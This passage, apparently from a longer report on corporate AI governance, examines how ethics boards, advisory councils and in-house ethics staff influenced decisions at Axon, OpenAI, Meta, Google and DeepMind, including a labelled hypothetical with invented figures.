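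Schuett and colleagues see an ethics board as only an additional safety net, because other parts of a company could do everything it does. They think most of its value depends on whether its members are willing and able to pursue its mission, and a charter cannot guarantee that they are.

### The three lines of defence

Directors who can overturn a committee's decision need to know whether the committee or the executives are right. The three lines of defence model is meant to give them a source of information that the executives do not control. It became popular in banking after failures of risk management helped cause the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

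The three lines are the product managers, the risk and compliance staff who challenge them, and the internal auditors who check both. In Schuett's version for AI companies, the managers are responsible for the risk, so they too have to tell the directors how much of it remains.

Suppose a product manager says that a chatbot refuses to give instructions for self-harm. A member of the risk team asks how the engineers tested this and whether they tried languages other than English. An internal auditor checks all the chatbots, finds that two never went through the risk team's review, and tells the directors. The auditor might also hire outsiders to attack the chatbot or look for loopholes in the review policy.

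An ethics board could share the auditors' role if it is independent of management, but it would then have to stay out of product design to avoid auditing its own advice. Schuett thinks big technology companies should have their existing internal auditors cover AI too, while smaller laboratories, which usually have no internal auditors, should appoint at least one.

Critics of the model have found weaknesses at every level. Companies have often rewarded product managers for profit rather than caution. Risk staff may work so closely with those managers that they adopt their attitudes, or may not realise they see only what the managers choose to show them. Internal auditors sometimes arrive too late or side with the executives. Extra layers cost money, and when several people are in charge of a risk, each may assume someone else is dealing with it.

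Schuett accepts these criticisms but thinks companies can avoid the problems by setting up the model well. This is plausible, but it makes the model hard to refute, because supporters can blame any failure on poor implementation. The auditing part has some support from studies in other industries, which have linked internal audit to stronger financial controls and to the prevention and detection of fraud. But fraud has a legal definition and leaves traces in the accounts, whereas an AI auditor may first have to establish what counts as unfair or dangerous.

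### One product under two designs

A hypothetical company has built a tool that sorts patients' messages to their clinics by urgency. Every three months, the clinics that want the tool receive 10,000 urgent messages from patients writing in a second language and 20,000 from other patients. Nurses who sort the messages by hand miss 6% of the urgent ones in both groups. The tool misses 12% of the urgent messages from second-language writers and 4% of those from other patients. Engineers could reduce the 12% to 5% in three months, but the company would lose a large contract because of the delay.

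In one version of the story, the company's panel can only advise. It reads the test results, notices the problem and recommends waiting for the repair. The executives decide the contract matters more and launch on time. The engineers move on to new features and do not repair the tool that year.

In the other version, the company has a review committee whose veto only the directors can overturn. The committee reads the same results, reaches the same conclusion and refuses to approve the launch. The executives appeal to the directors, who let the veto stand after the internal auditors confirm the test results. The engineers repair the tool, and it goes on sale three months late.

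| Urgent messages overlooked in the first year (invented figures) | Advisory panel | Committee with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Second-language writers | 4,800 | 2,100 |
| Other patients | 3,200 | 3,600 |
| Total | 8,000 | 5,700 |

Both groups of reviewers find the problem and recommend the same remedy. The results begin to differ at the third of the five steps from review to effect, when someone has to decide whether to adopt the recommendation. The veto prevents 2,300 oversights, but it also makes the other patients wait three months for a tool that would have served them better than the nurses do. The clinics overlook 400 more of these patients' urgent messages as a result. A committee that considered only the worst-affected patients would miss this harm.

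The veto helps only when reviewers have noticed a real problem, the executives want to go ahead anyway and the directors do not overturn it. If the test data had included no second-language writers, neither group would have found the problem. If the executives had accepted the panel's advice, the advice would have worked as well as a veto.

The quiet early fixes that Crampton and others describe may also depend partly on a veto, if engineers make them to avoid a refusal at the end.

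### Taking the powers back

One objection is that a company able to grant these powers can also withdraw them. If a committee's veto rests on an internal policy, the chief executive may be able to rewrite the policy, replace the members or close the committee, and will be most tempted to do so when the committee is about to block something valuable. Even a veto that only the directors can overturn leaves the final decision to people who have a legal duty to act in the company's best interests.

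Supporters reply that legal structure can make withdrawal harder. A contract with an external board does this only weakly. Schuett and colleagues point out that the board cannot force the company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence of a breach is liability under the contract. A rich company might accept having to pay in order to go ahead with a launch.

Rights attached to shares are stronger, because company law protects them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, and that number is designed to grow to a majority. The trustees therefore help choose the people who can dismiss the chief executive. This power works slowly, so it could discourage a pattern of reckless decisions but might come too late to stop a particular launch. It also may not be permanent, since shareholders can sometimes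 change the rights attached to a class of shares. The trustees' security then depends on how large a majority the change requires and whether the trustees must consent to it.

A board protected from the company's control may make bad decisions too, and someone has to be able to correct them. Schuett and colleagues suggest a central organisation to oversee the ethics boards of several companies. The law may also limit how much power a company can hand over, and investors may not want to fund a company whose products an outside board can block.

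### Predictions about powers

If this view is right, ethics bodies with a veto, secure posts and a right to publish should change AI outcomes more than bodies without them. The best test of this prediction, as of the sceptics' predictions, is in cases where following the advice would cost the company money.

If this view is right, each power should have its own visible effect. Where reviewers have a veto, companies should delay or drop some launches that their executives wanted. Where reviewers' jobs are secure, they should be able to object to an important product and still be employed a year later. Where reviewers can publish, companies should follow their advice more often, because ignoring it would be embarrassing. The powers should also work better together, since a reviewer who fears dismissal may never use a veto.

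If the insiders are right, however, products that reviewers see at the design stage should cause fewer problems after release than similar products they see only at the end, even if the reviewers have no veto.

Comparisons between companies could mislead, because a careful company may be more willing to give its reviewers power and would release safer products anyway. A company that changed its reviewers' powers while keeping the same managers and similar products would provide better evidence. An unused veto may mean that product teams fix their systems before submitting them, or that the committee approves everything. Records of late changes to products could help show which.

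The view that internal oversight works when it has real powers would be weaker if powerful committees approved harmful products about as often as advisory panels did, or if companies routinely removed a power the first time someone used it.

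## Whether companies follow advisory boards when the advice is costly

When a company rejects its advisory board's advice, members can object publicly or resign. The clearest evidence of how much this achieves comes from OpenAI and from Axon, the maker of Tasers and police body cameras. At both companies, outside advisers opposed a product that the chief executive had personally promoted. Google and DeepMind provide older, shorter examples.

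### Axon's promise on face recognition

Axon set up its ethics board in 2018 to advise on AI products for the police. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the company wanted guidance and did not ask the members to approve particular products. Some civil rights advocates refused to join, partly because members had to sign confidentiality agreements. The board's 11 members in 2019 included technologists, lawyers and people who had worked in law enforcement.

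Board members sent detailed questions to Axon's engineers, and the company never refused them information. Their confidentiality agreements let them discuss a product once it was public but not anything the company abandoned, so they could not publicly discuss what would be the board's clearest successes, any product Axon dropped on the board's advice.

Face recognition took up more of the board's time than any other product. The members concluded that it was not reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras. It was less accurate for women, young people and people of colour, and a false match is especially dangerous when a police officer acts on it. They asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products for its cameras or its evidence storage service. Biometric Update reported that they also found problems with three uses that seemed less controversial: identifying drivers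 who had forgotten their licence, finding missing people and checking faces against a short "most wanted" list.

In June 2019 Axon accepted its advisory board's advice and withheld face-matching technology from its police cameras. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said that the current technology "raises serious ethical concerns", according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019). Because the company withheld a product, the advice reached the fourth of the five steps from review to effect. It probably reached the fifth as well, since Axon supplied cameras and software to 47 of the 69 largest American police agencies, and those cameras could have been checking the faces of a great many people.

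But Axon gave up little by following the advice. It had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product. In August 2018, ten months before the board's report, Smith had already said on an earnings call that the technology was not accurate enough for body cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. The board had first met that April and may have influenced his opinion, but he already partly agreed with its members before they published their report. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, had no part in the board and has also held back from using face recognition on body cameras to identify people proactively.

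The board may have contributed mainly by turning Smith's doubts into a public promise, which is more embarrassing to abandon. Its members also say they got Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data and to support laws on number plate readers.

### The Taser drone

Axon first described a Taser-equipped drone to its ethics board more than a year before the public heard of the plan. Police would use the drone to disarm someone from a distance when an officer might otherwise shoot. The members feared that police would misuse it, that it would lead to more force and that heavily policed communities would suffer most. They voted 8 to 4 against even a limited pilot, according to *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) from the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that ran the board's meetings and research.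 The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report.

A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much bigger plan. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) describes drones that would wait in boxes on school ceilings until a teacher pressed a panic button, when a trained pilot would take control remotely. The plan depended on live surveillance, which the board had warned against for years. The board had never considered using drones against mass shootings. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, says in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that he "begged" Smith not to go public without the consultation that the board's operating principles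 required.

Nine members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time, they said, Axon had also broken its commitment to consult them, and they had lost faith in the company.

Sources disagree about how many colleagues stayed on the board after they left. The Policing Project and Police Magazine report that the board had 13 members, while Barrett and The Markup report 12. The Policing Project was in the best position to know. The lower figure may come from the vote on the pilot, in which 12 people took part.

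Smith announced a pause on 5 June 2022, three days after unveiling the plan. The members published their statement the next day, but Smith already knew that some of them were leaving and called their departure "unfortunate". The vote against the pilot had not kept Smith from announcing the plan, but the resignations and the public outcry together stopped the project within days. Nobody can separate their effects, because they came at the same time and for much the same reasons.

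The board's advice therefore failed at the third step, when Smith decided to go ahead, and the protest took the matter to the fourth step. It is less clear whether this changed what happened to anyone. Smith said the delivery date in the announcement was a few years away and had only ever been a possibility. Axon might have dropped or changed the school drone by then even if no one had resigned.

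### What Axon did next

In January 2023 the former members published the report they had been working on. They recommended accuracy and safety thresholds for Taser drones, approval by local lawmakers, and a rule that a human must always decide whether to use force. They no longer had a formal way to present these recommendations to the company.

Axon had replaced them in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led the new council, which advised on "a limited number of products per year." It found no reports from the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports seemed to be gone too. One shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, asked investors to vote to end the drone project and complained that Smith had not promised to heed the new council either. Axon replied that a drone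 could probably have replaced lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings, but did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it.

By April 2023, ten months after the pause, Axon was again publicly describing robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a long-term opportunity. That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which could distract people with a noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle. In September Axon said it was still exploring the Taser drone and had none for sale.

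Axon's drone business has grown since then. In May 2024 it agreed to buy Dedrone, an airspace security company (MergerLinks, *Axon to acquire Dedrone*, 2024). DRONELIFE (2025) described Sky-Hero's indoor drone as a way for SWAT teams to look inside a building before entering. In February 2026 Axon invested in The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes technology for autonomous drones. More than 50 military units use that technology (Kyiv Post, *Ukraine’s The Fourth Law Secures Investment From Axon*). Axon also led a $10.4 million funding round for another Ukrainian drone maker (Kyiv Post, *Axon Takes Strategic Stake in Ukrainian Drone Maker Buntar Aerospace*, 2026).

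None of these deals is for the Taser drone that the board opposed, and Axon has not been reported to sell one. A drone that scouts a building raises different questions from one that shocks the people inside. But Axon now has far more drone expertise than it had in 2022, and the people who objected then no longer see its plans.

### Face recognition in Edmonton

The promise on face recognition lasted longer. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, became the first in the world to test Axon's face recognition body cameras, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Up to 50 officers wore the cameras, which searched for faces whenever they were actively recording. The officers received no alerts, and trained staff checked possible matches later. One watch list had 6,341 people police had flagged, for instance as violent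 or likely to escape. Another had 724 people wanted for serious crimes. Together, the lists are much longer than the short "most wanted" list that had already troubled the board in 2019.

Axon says it has kept its word. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, argues that the technology has become much more accurate, that rules for overseeing it are clearer and that the trial is research rather than a launch. Smith also writes that Axon never stopped studying face recognition in the laboratory and is proceeding with "insights from" its new ethics council. Smith does not disclose in the post what the council advised.

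The old board had not permanently ruled out face recognition. Its members opposed deploying it at least until it was far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups, when they planned to discuss whether it could ever be justified. It is unclear whether Axon has met these conditions. Axon concedes in the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* that distance, lighting and camera angle can make such systems less accurate for people with darker skin. Friedman wants the company to disclose its evaluations.

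The board had also said that no jurisdiction should adopt the technology without an open, democratic process. Edmonton's police sent their privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, on the day they announced the trial, and began the trial the next day. McLeod maintains that pilots need the same privacy assessment as any other project, while the police say they only had to submit the assessment, not wait for an answer, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The city's police commission, a civilian oversight body, had reviewed the project in September and raised no objection.

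Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that a fault prevented any matching for a week of the trial, and that the police asked to continue for three more weeks in January. In mid-April 2026 the commissioner was still reviewing the project, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). The head of the police commission expected a report from the police before they took any further action.

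Axon's promise therefore kept face recognition off its cameras for about six and a half years, the last three and a half after most of the board had resigned. The delay, a real effect if the board caused it, gave the technology time to improve and legislators time to act. It did not lead to a permanent ban, which the board had not asked for.

### OpenAI's adult mode

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, made up of eight specialists in subjects such as psychology, psychiatry and children's use of technology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says their role is to advise and ask questions, and that the company remains "responsible for the decisions we make".

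Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on social media that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. He had not warned the staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman defended the decision by saying OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", and that he also suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue.

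OpenAI briefed the council on the project in January 2026, after missing the original December launch date. All eight members opposed the project, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They argued that people could become emotionally dependent on an erotic chatbot and that minors would find ways to use it. One member mentioned ChatGPT users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach".

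The council had identified a problem and recommended a remedy, but managers rejected the remedy. The company told the council that it intended to go ahead, and it now planned a text-only launch in the first quarter of 2026.

OpenAI did take the council's advice on matters where it had less to lose. Members helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to word a message telling parents that their child might be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says the company also worked with the council on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. This fits the sceptics' prediction that a company will accept advice that improves a product but reject advice to give one up.

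In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode again. Futurism reported that OpenAI still hoped to launch it in about a month. But on 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the project indefinitely, and the company confirmed this.

### Why OpenAI changed its mind

News reports give at least six reasons why OpenAI dropped its plans for an adult chatbot. Most come from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times or The Wall Street Journal, and other outlets then repeated them. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) have the fullest summaries.

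| Reported cause | Why it may have mattered | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The council | OpenAI now wants long-term research on emotional attachment, one of the council's two main worries | The company continued for about two months after hearing the objection |
| Staff | Some thought the project did not fit OpenAI's mission, and a senior employee left over it | Staff had been unhappy since October |
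| Investors | Some saw a "relatively small upside" and a large risk to OpenAI's reputation | The evidence is two unnamed people |
| Age checks | The system mistook at least a tenth of minors for adults | A fault that engineers can fix justifies a delay, and OpenAI called the error rate normal for the industry |
| Training | Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out | This too could have meant a delay |
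| Strategy | OpenAI closed its video app Sora in the same week and wanted to drop "side quests" | A change of strategy does not explain the call for research into harm |

The age checks were a serious obstacle. The Decoder reports an error rate of about 12% at one point and roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. At that rate, the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults, which supported the council's second objection, that minors would get in. OpenAI could hardly have launched an erotic service with such unreliable checks while facing at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths.

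According to The Next Web, the investors may have been decisive. The timing points to them more than to the council, since OpenAI knew the council's opinion in January and changed course only in March. Investors also control funding that the company needs. But they were partly worried about OpenAI's reputation, and part of that risk came from launching a sexual product that the company's own experts had opposed. The Wall Street Journal made that opposition public shortly before the final decision, so the council may have had more influence through the newspaper than in its meeting with OpenAI.

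The company was cutting minor products to concentrate on coding tools and a "super app", so it might have dropped adult mode even if all eight advisers had liked it. Several of the causes could each have been enough, in which case the decision would have been the same without any one of them.

Raising concerns was a greater personal risk for OpenAI's staff than for its advisers. TechRadar reported that Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost that job in January, soon after raising concerns about adult mode. OpenAI said the departure was unrelated to those concerns and cited an allegation of discrimination, which Beiermeister called "absolutely false".

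Adult mode has reached the fourth step, since the company is withholding it, but how much the council influenced that decision is uncertain. The decision also isn't final. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, people inside OpenAI had discussed scrapping the project, but the company announced that it would wait for research. In September 2026, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

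### Google's council and DeepMind Health's reviewers

The outside council that Google announced in March 2019 never gave any advice. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one of its eight members, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and the foundation's position on climate change. Another member withdrew, and Google then cancelled the council. The protest quickly ended the council but did not change Google's products.

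DeepMind tried a more independent arrangement for its health business. In 2016 it appointed nine unpaid outsiders to examine that work, including Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to signs of kidney injury. The reviewers could publish their findings, so they could criticise the company publicly without resigning. They issued reports in 2017 and 2018.

In its second report, the review panel asked how DeepMind could keep its promises if its parent company, Alphabet, later told it to break them. That November, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended. The reviewers had found a problem and described it in public, but they had no power over a reorganisation that made the problem more pressing and abolished their posts.

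### What resignation and publicity add

Private advice worked best at Axon in 2019, when the chief executive already had doubts and no product was in development. It did not stop the Taser drone or, at first, adult mode. In both cases, the company stopped only after other people got involved.

When advisers resign, people outside the company learn that something is wrong. Customers, investors and journalists can't easily judge a drone they have never seen, but they can understand that nine of Axon's own advisers resigned over it. The company also loses the use of their names. Resigning probably had more effect at Axon than another vote would have had, particularly as the members were free to discuss the plan once Smith had announced it.

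Members can use resignation as leverage only once, and they lose their access when they leave. In their resignation statement, Axon's former board members wrote that serving had shown them what police suppliers were "thinking about producing in the future". About four members stayed, but the board did not survive, and Axon could then choose a successor that published less. If the nine who resigned had stayed, they might have been able to question the Edmonton trial before it began, but Axon might also have kept ignoring them while benefiting from their reputations.

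Reviewers who make their objections public without resigning can keep their access. DeepMind Health's reviewers could do this by design, while the objections of OpenAI's council came out through the press. Going public is less dramatic than resigning, and it depends on someone outside the company caring about the findings. A company can also respond by telling its advisers less next time. A right to publish is therefore worth more when it comes with a right to information, which Axon's board had under its operating principles until Smith disregarded them.

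The effects varied widely in how long they lasted. Axon avoided face recognition trials for six and a half years. Within ten months of pausing the Taser drone, it was discussing armed robots on a website, although selling a drone would be a much more serious reversal. OpenAI's decision had held for more than five months by September 2026. All three decisions were postponements, and the advisers could not make them permanent.

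The protest did no obvious lasting damage to Axon's business, and revenue rose from about $1.2 billion in 2022 to $2.8 billion in 2025 (Axon, 2026). Ryan Calo, one of the nine who resigned, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" because ethics is not legally binding and commercial interests can easily override it.

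## Whether ethics officers and in-house teams can hold their ground

On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* revealed Meta's internal chatbot rules, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules, according to the document as reported in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Global News' republication of the Reuters story.

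Meta's ethics officer was listed among the people who had approved the rules, so the officer could not claim to have been bypassed, as Axon's advisers could.

### What the approval shows

The rules ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors what to accept when they built and trained the chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or to invent a story about a real person's illness if it added that the story was untrue.

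A company can evidently give an ethics officer a place in the approval process and still adopt a rule that it cannot defend in public. The reason is less clear. The officer may have read the passage about children and accepted it, overlooked it among 200 pages, or objected and then given in. Someone may also have added the passage after the officer approved an earlier version. The remedy depends on the cause. An officer who had too little time needs more staff, but one who gave in needs more power.

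The people who drafted the rules had probably thought about the subject, because they also barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. But this doesn't show what each approver read.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company should never have allowed such conversations. *Hawley opens probe into Meta after reports of AI romantic exchanges* (Miller, 2025) quotes a longer reply in which Meta distinguished its policies from the "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" in which teams had worked through hypothetical cases. If so, the chief ethicist may have approved a sound policy with bad examples attached. But people who train chatbots probably learn what a policy means in practice from its examples, so an ethics review that skipped them would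 have missed the part most likely to affect children.

Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them. Stone said the company had not revised other passages Reuters had pointed out, and Meta declined to release the new version. Josh Hawley, who chairs the US Senate's subcommittee on crime, demanded every version of the rules in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025). He also asked who had approved the rules and how long they had been in force. The earlier versions could show whether the ethicist had approved the passage about children or someone had added it later.

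### Meta's safety staff

Other employees had objected to romantic chatbots more than a year earlier. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes their messages, which became public in January 2026 in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic AI characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block these characters. Both were judging whether a product was acceptable, much as an ethics officer would, though neither had "ethics" in their title.

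Safety staff seem to have won part of the argument. In February an employee reported that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also opposed romantic exchanges between adults and under-age characters, and wanted to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers. But according to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". Safety staff also lost on parental controls. One employee wrote in March that they had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the managers of the AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

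New Mexico argues that Zuckerberg drove the company to reject its safety staff's recommendations. Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking documents and says even those selected show him ordering protections for younger users. The filing included no messages written by Zuckerberg, so its evidence of what he wanted comes from colleagues.

Even the protections he reportedly supported did not reliably reach the product. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included sexualised under-age characters and engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, a professor, cited Meta's own tests, in which the chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time. That figure is a maximum, and McCoy was an expert witness for New Mexico, which was suing Meta. But if chatbots often break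 the rules, an ethics officer who only reviews the rules has limited influence over what children see. Managers had accepted some of the advice, and the failure came at the fourth of the five steps from review to effect, when engineers had to make the system comply.

In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it could build a new version. Safety staff had raised concerns two years earlier. In the meantime the company had faced newspaper investigations, a Senate inquiry and a lawsuit about to go to trial, so the staff's advice was probably not the main cause.

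Their messages may still have mattered as evidence. The state sued Meta over child safety on its platforms generally and alleged, among other things, that Meta had called them safe despite repeated warnings from its own employees. The state has since won a judgment worth $942 million, including five years of measures to reduce the harm, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. Ignoring a written warning can therefore become expensive, which gives managers a reason to listen but also a reason to discourage staff from putting warnings in writing.

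Another former Meta executive, who had overseen responsible innovation, has described being overruled. The executive told a Tennessee jury that Zuckerberg had dismissed concerns that image filters imitating cosmetic surgery could harm teenagers, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*. The executive also testified that Meta's employees generally mean well about users' safety. Both statements could easily be true, since well-meaning staff can find a problem and recommend a remedy without having any say in the decision.

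### OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist

Chloé Bakalar joined OpenAI as its head of AI ethics in August 2025 and left in July 2026 without a public announcement, according to a Financial Times report republished by Female Invest. Bakalar worked on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and debates about machine consciousness. A person familiar with the role told the newspaper that Bakalar was the company's only dedicated ethicist.

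Kanchwala (2026), in *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?*, writes that OpenAI currently has no replacement for Bakalar. Ramesh (2026), in *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure*, goes further, reporting that the company has no plans to replace Bakalar directly. OpenAI said that AI ethics is not the responsibility of one person or team, and that several research teams consider ethics as they build models. Its statement gave no reason for the departure, and Bakalar declined to comment.

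Bakalar had recently made a similar point at a conference, saying that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that a company developing AI should never have just one person as its ethical centre. The remarks appear in *«الأخلاق» تقدم استقالتها من «أوبن إيه آي»* (Rosner-Uddin and Criddle, 2026), an Arabic translation of the Financial Times report. But a company can follow that advice either by adding people to share the work or by having no specialist at all, which is what OpenAI has done for now, if the reports are right.

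It is hard to say what OpenAI lost when Bakalar left. Researchers who build the models may consider ethics carefully, and they can change a model more easily than a lone ethicist can, but they also have other goals and would be judging their own work. The public does not know of any OpenAI product that changed because of Bakalar's advice, so the departure alone is not evidence that later products will be worse.

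Two other senior people left OpenAI at about the same time. Johannes Heidecke, who led the safety systems team, left during a reorganisation that brought safety and research staff closer together. Kanchwala reports that OpenAI wanted safety work to have a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches, and that Heidecke had not publicly disagreed with the company over safety. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, left after nearly nine years and said there was no single reason.

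### Dismissals and closures since 2020

Other companies that closed an ethics team have said that its work would continue elsewhere. The table includes some OpenAI staff who worked on the dangers of advanced AI rather than on ethics or fairness, because they too had to persuade a company to slow down or change its plans.

| Date | What happened | Explanation given | What became of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
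| December 2020 to February 2021 | Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell | Google said that Gebru had resigned, which Gebru denied, and that Mitchell had broken rules on confidential files | The team continued under new leadership |
| November 2022 | Twitter laid off its machine learning ethics team | Its new owner, Elon Musk, said the company was losing over $4 million a day | No known successor team |
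| March 2023 | Microsoft laid off the rest of its Ethics and Society team | Microsoft said it had added responsible AI staff in its product teams and central office | The central office still reviews sensitive uses |
| November 2023 | Meta broke up its Responsible AI team | Meta said most members would join its generative AI group and keep supporting responsible AI | Some staff still reviewed chatbots, with the results described above |
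| May 2024 | Jan Leike, head of alignment at OpenAI, resigned | Leike said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety | By August, about half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had left |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher, left OpenAI | Brundage had faced problems over publishing research | The chief economist took over part of the work, and other staff moved |
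| July 2026 | OpenAI's head of ethics left | None | OpenAI says several research teams do it |

Google's case is the closest to what sceptics would expect. Gebru left during a dispute with managers over a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Less than three months later Google dismissed Mitchell, who had publicly supported Gebru, though it gave other reasons. The paper still came out in 2021, and it criticised a whole class of systems rather than trying to stop a particular launch. The case is therefore better evidence that in-house researchers can lose their jobs after a dispute over criticism than that their absence made a product worse.

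Twitter's layoffs are weaker evidence that ethics staff were a target, because Musk dismissed about half the workforce at the same time. They did end a team that had published audits of Twitter's own algorithms. Microsoft's case is harder to judge. It cut 10,000 jobs, less than 5% of its workforce, but eliminated the whole Ethics and Society team. That team once had about 30 members, and a reorganisation in October 2022 had already left it with about seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which does hundreds of reviews a year, so at least some of this work continued. However, the number of reviews doesn't show whether the remaining staff asked the same questions as the old team or had as much influence on designers.

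Ethical review at Meta survived the end of the Responsible AI team. Safety staff objected to romantic chatbots only two months later, and the company still had a chief ethicist to approve its rules. It is unknown whether the old team would have done better. Its members might have caught the passage about children, or they might have lost the same arguments with managers.

Teams can also shrink without a dismissal or an announcement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks, and that only about 16 remained. He did not think the departures were coordinated and described "people sort of individually giving up". Leike's resignation was more public and came with a clear accusation, reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company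 prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). When Brundage left that autumn, the company kept some of the work going, but Fortune noted that he had not specified how it was redeploying the other staff.

The table cannot show how often companies get rid of ethics staff, because teams that survive rarely make the news. Francesca Rossi, for example, was IBM's global AI ethics leader in both 2022 and 2025. But a long career does not prove that a post is secure. A reviewer may keep a job because the company tolerates criticism or because the reviewer rarely criticizes it.

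### Who takes the risk

Most ethics workers never make the news, and many will not talk to researchers. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 professionals for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and interviewed 25. Most of the 25 worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without that focus. Their employers ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. Before the interviews, the researchers spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. One of the four researchers worked at Google.

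Many of the people who refused to take part mentioned confidentiality agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. Four participants would not let the researchers record them. The sample may therefore lack the people with the most to lose. It may also contain unusually many people with complaints, particularly among those who had already left their companies.

Interviewees said that most engineers and product managers were friendly and liked the idea of ethical AI. Difficulties arose when a recommendation took time or money. Product managers controlled both, and senior leaders set launch dates partly to satisfy investors. A former ethics worker, given the pseudonym Morgan, said that sometimes no vice president would support delaying "somebody's product launch because there's some ethical issue".

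Ali and colleagues explain how a company's ethical problems become a personal risk for its employees. Companies judge employees by figures such as revenue and monthly users, so an engineer who delays a launch to examine a possible harm may lose a promotion. If no rule requires the examination, the ethics worker has to ask for it as a favour, and may then be blamed for a missed deadline. Staying silent is also risky, because if the harm occurs, the worker will have known about it.

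One interviewee, called Dave in the study, had started his company's AI ethics programme and left for roughly this reason. He expected to be the first to see any serious problem around launch, and thought he might then have to become a whistleblower without any protection. He said people in such jobs were often too junior to be deciding whether to "pull the plug" on a product.

The burden was often heavier for people from groups that face discrimination. An interviewee called Ayesha, a Black woman, observed that those who cared most about the work tended to have experienced discrimination themselves. They were more likely to feel they had to speak up, and their colleagues could be more hostile when they did. Many interviewees mentioned Gebru, who is also a Black woman, as proof of the danger. One well-known departure may therefore make people at other companies more cautious, even if their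 own employers have never dismissed anyone for objecting.

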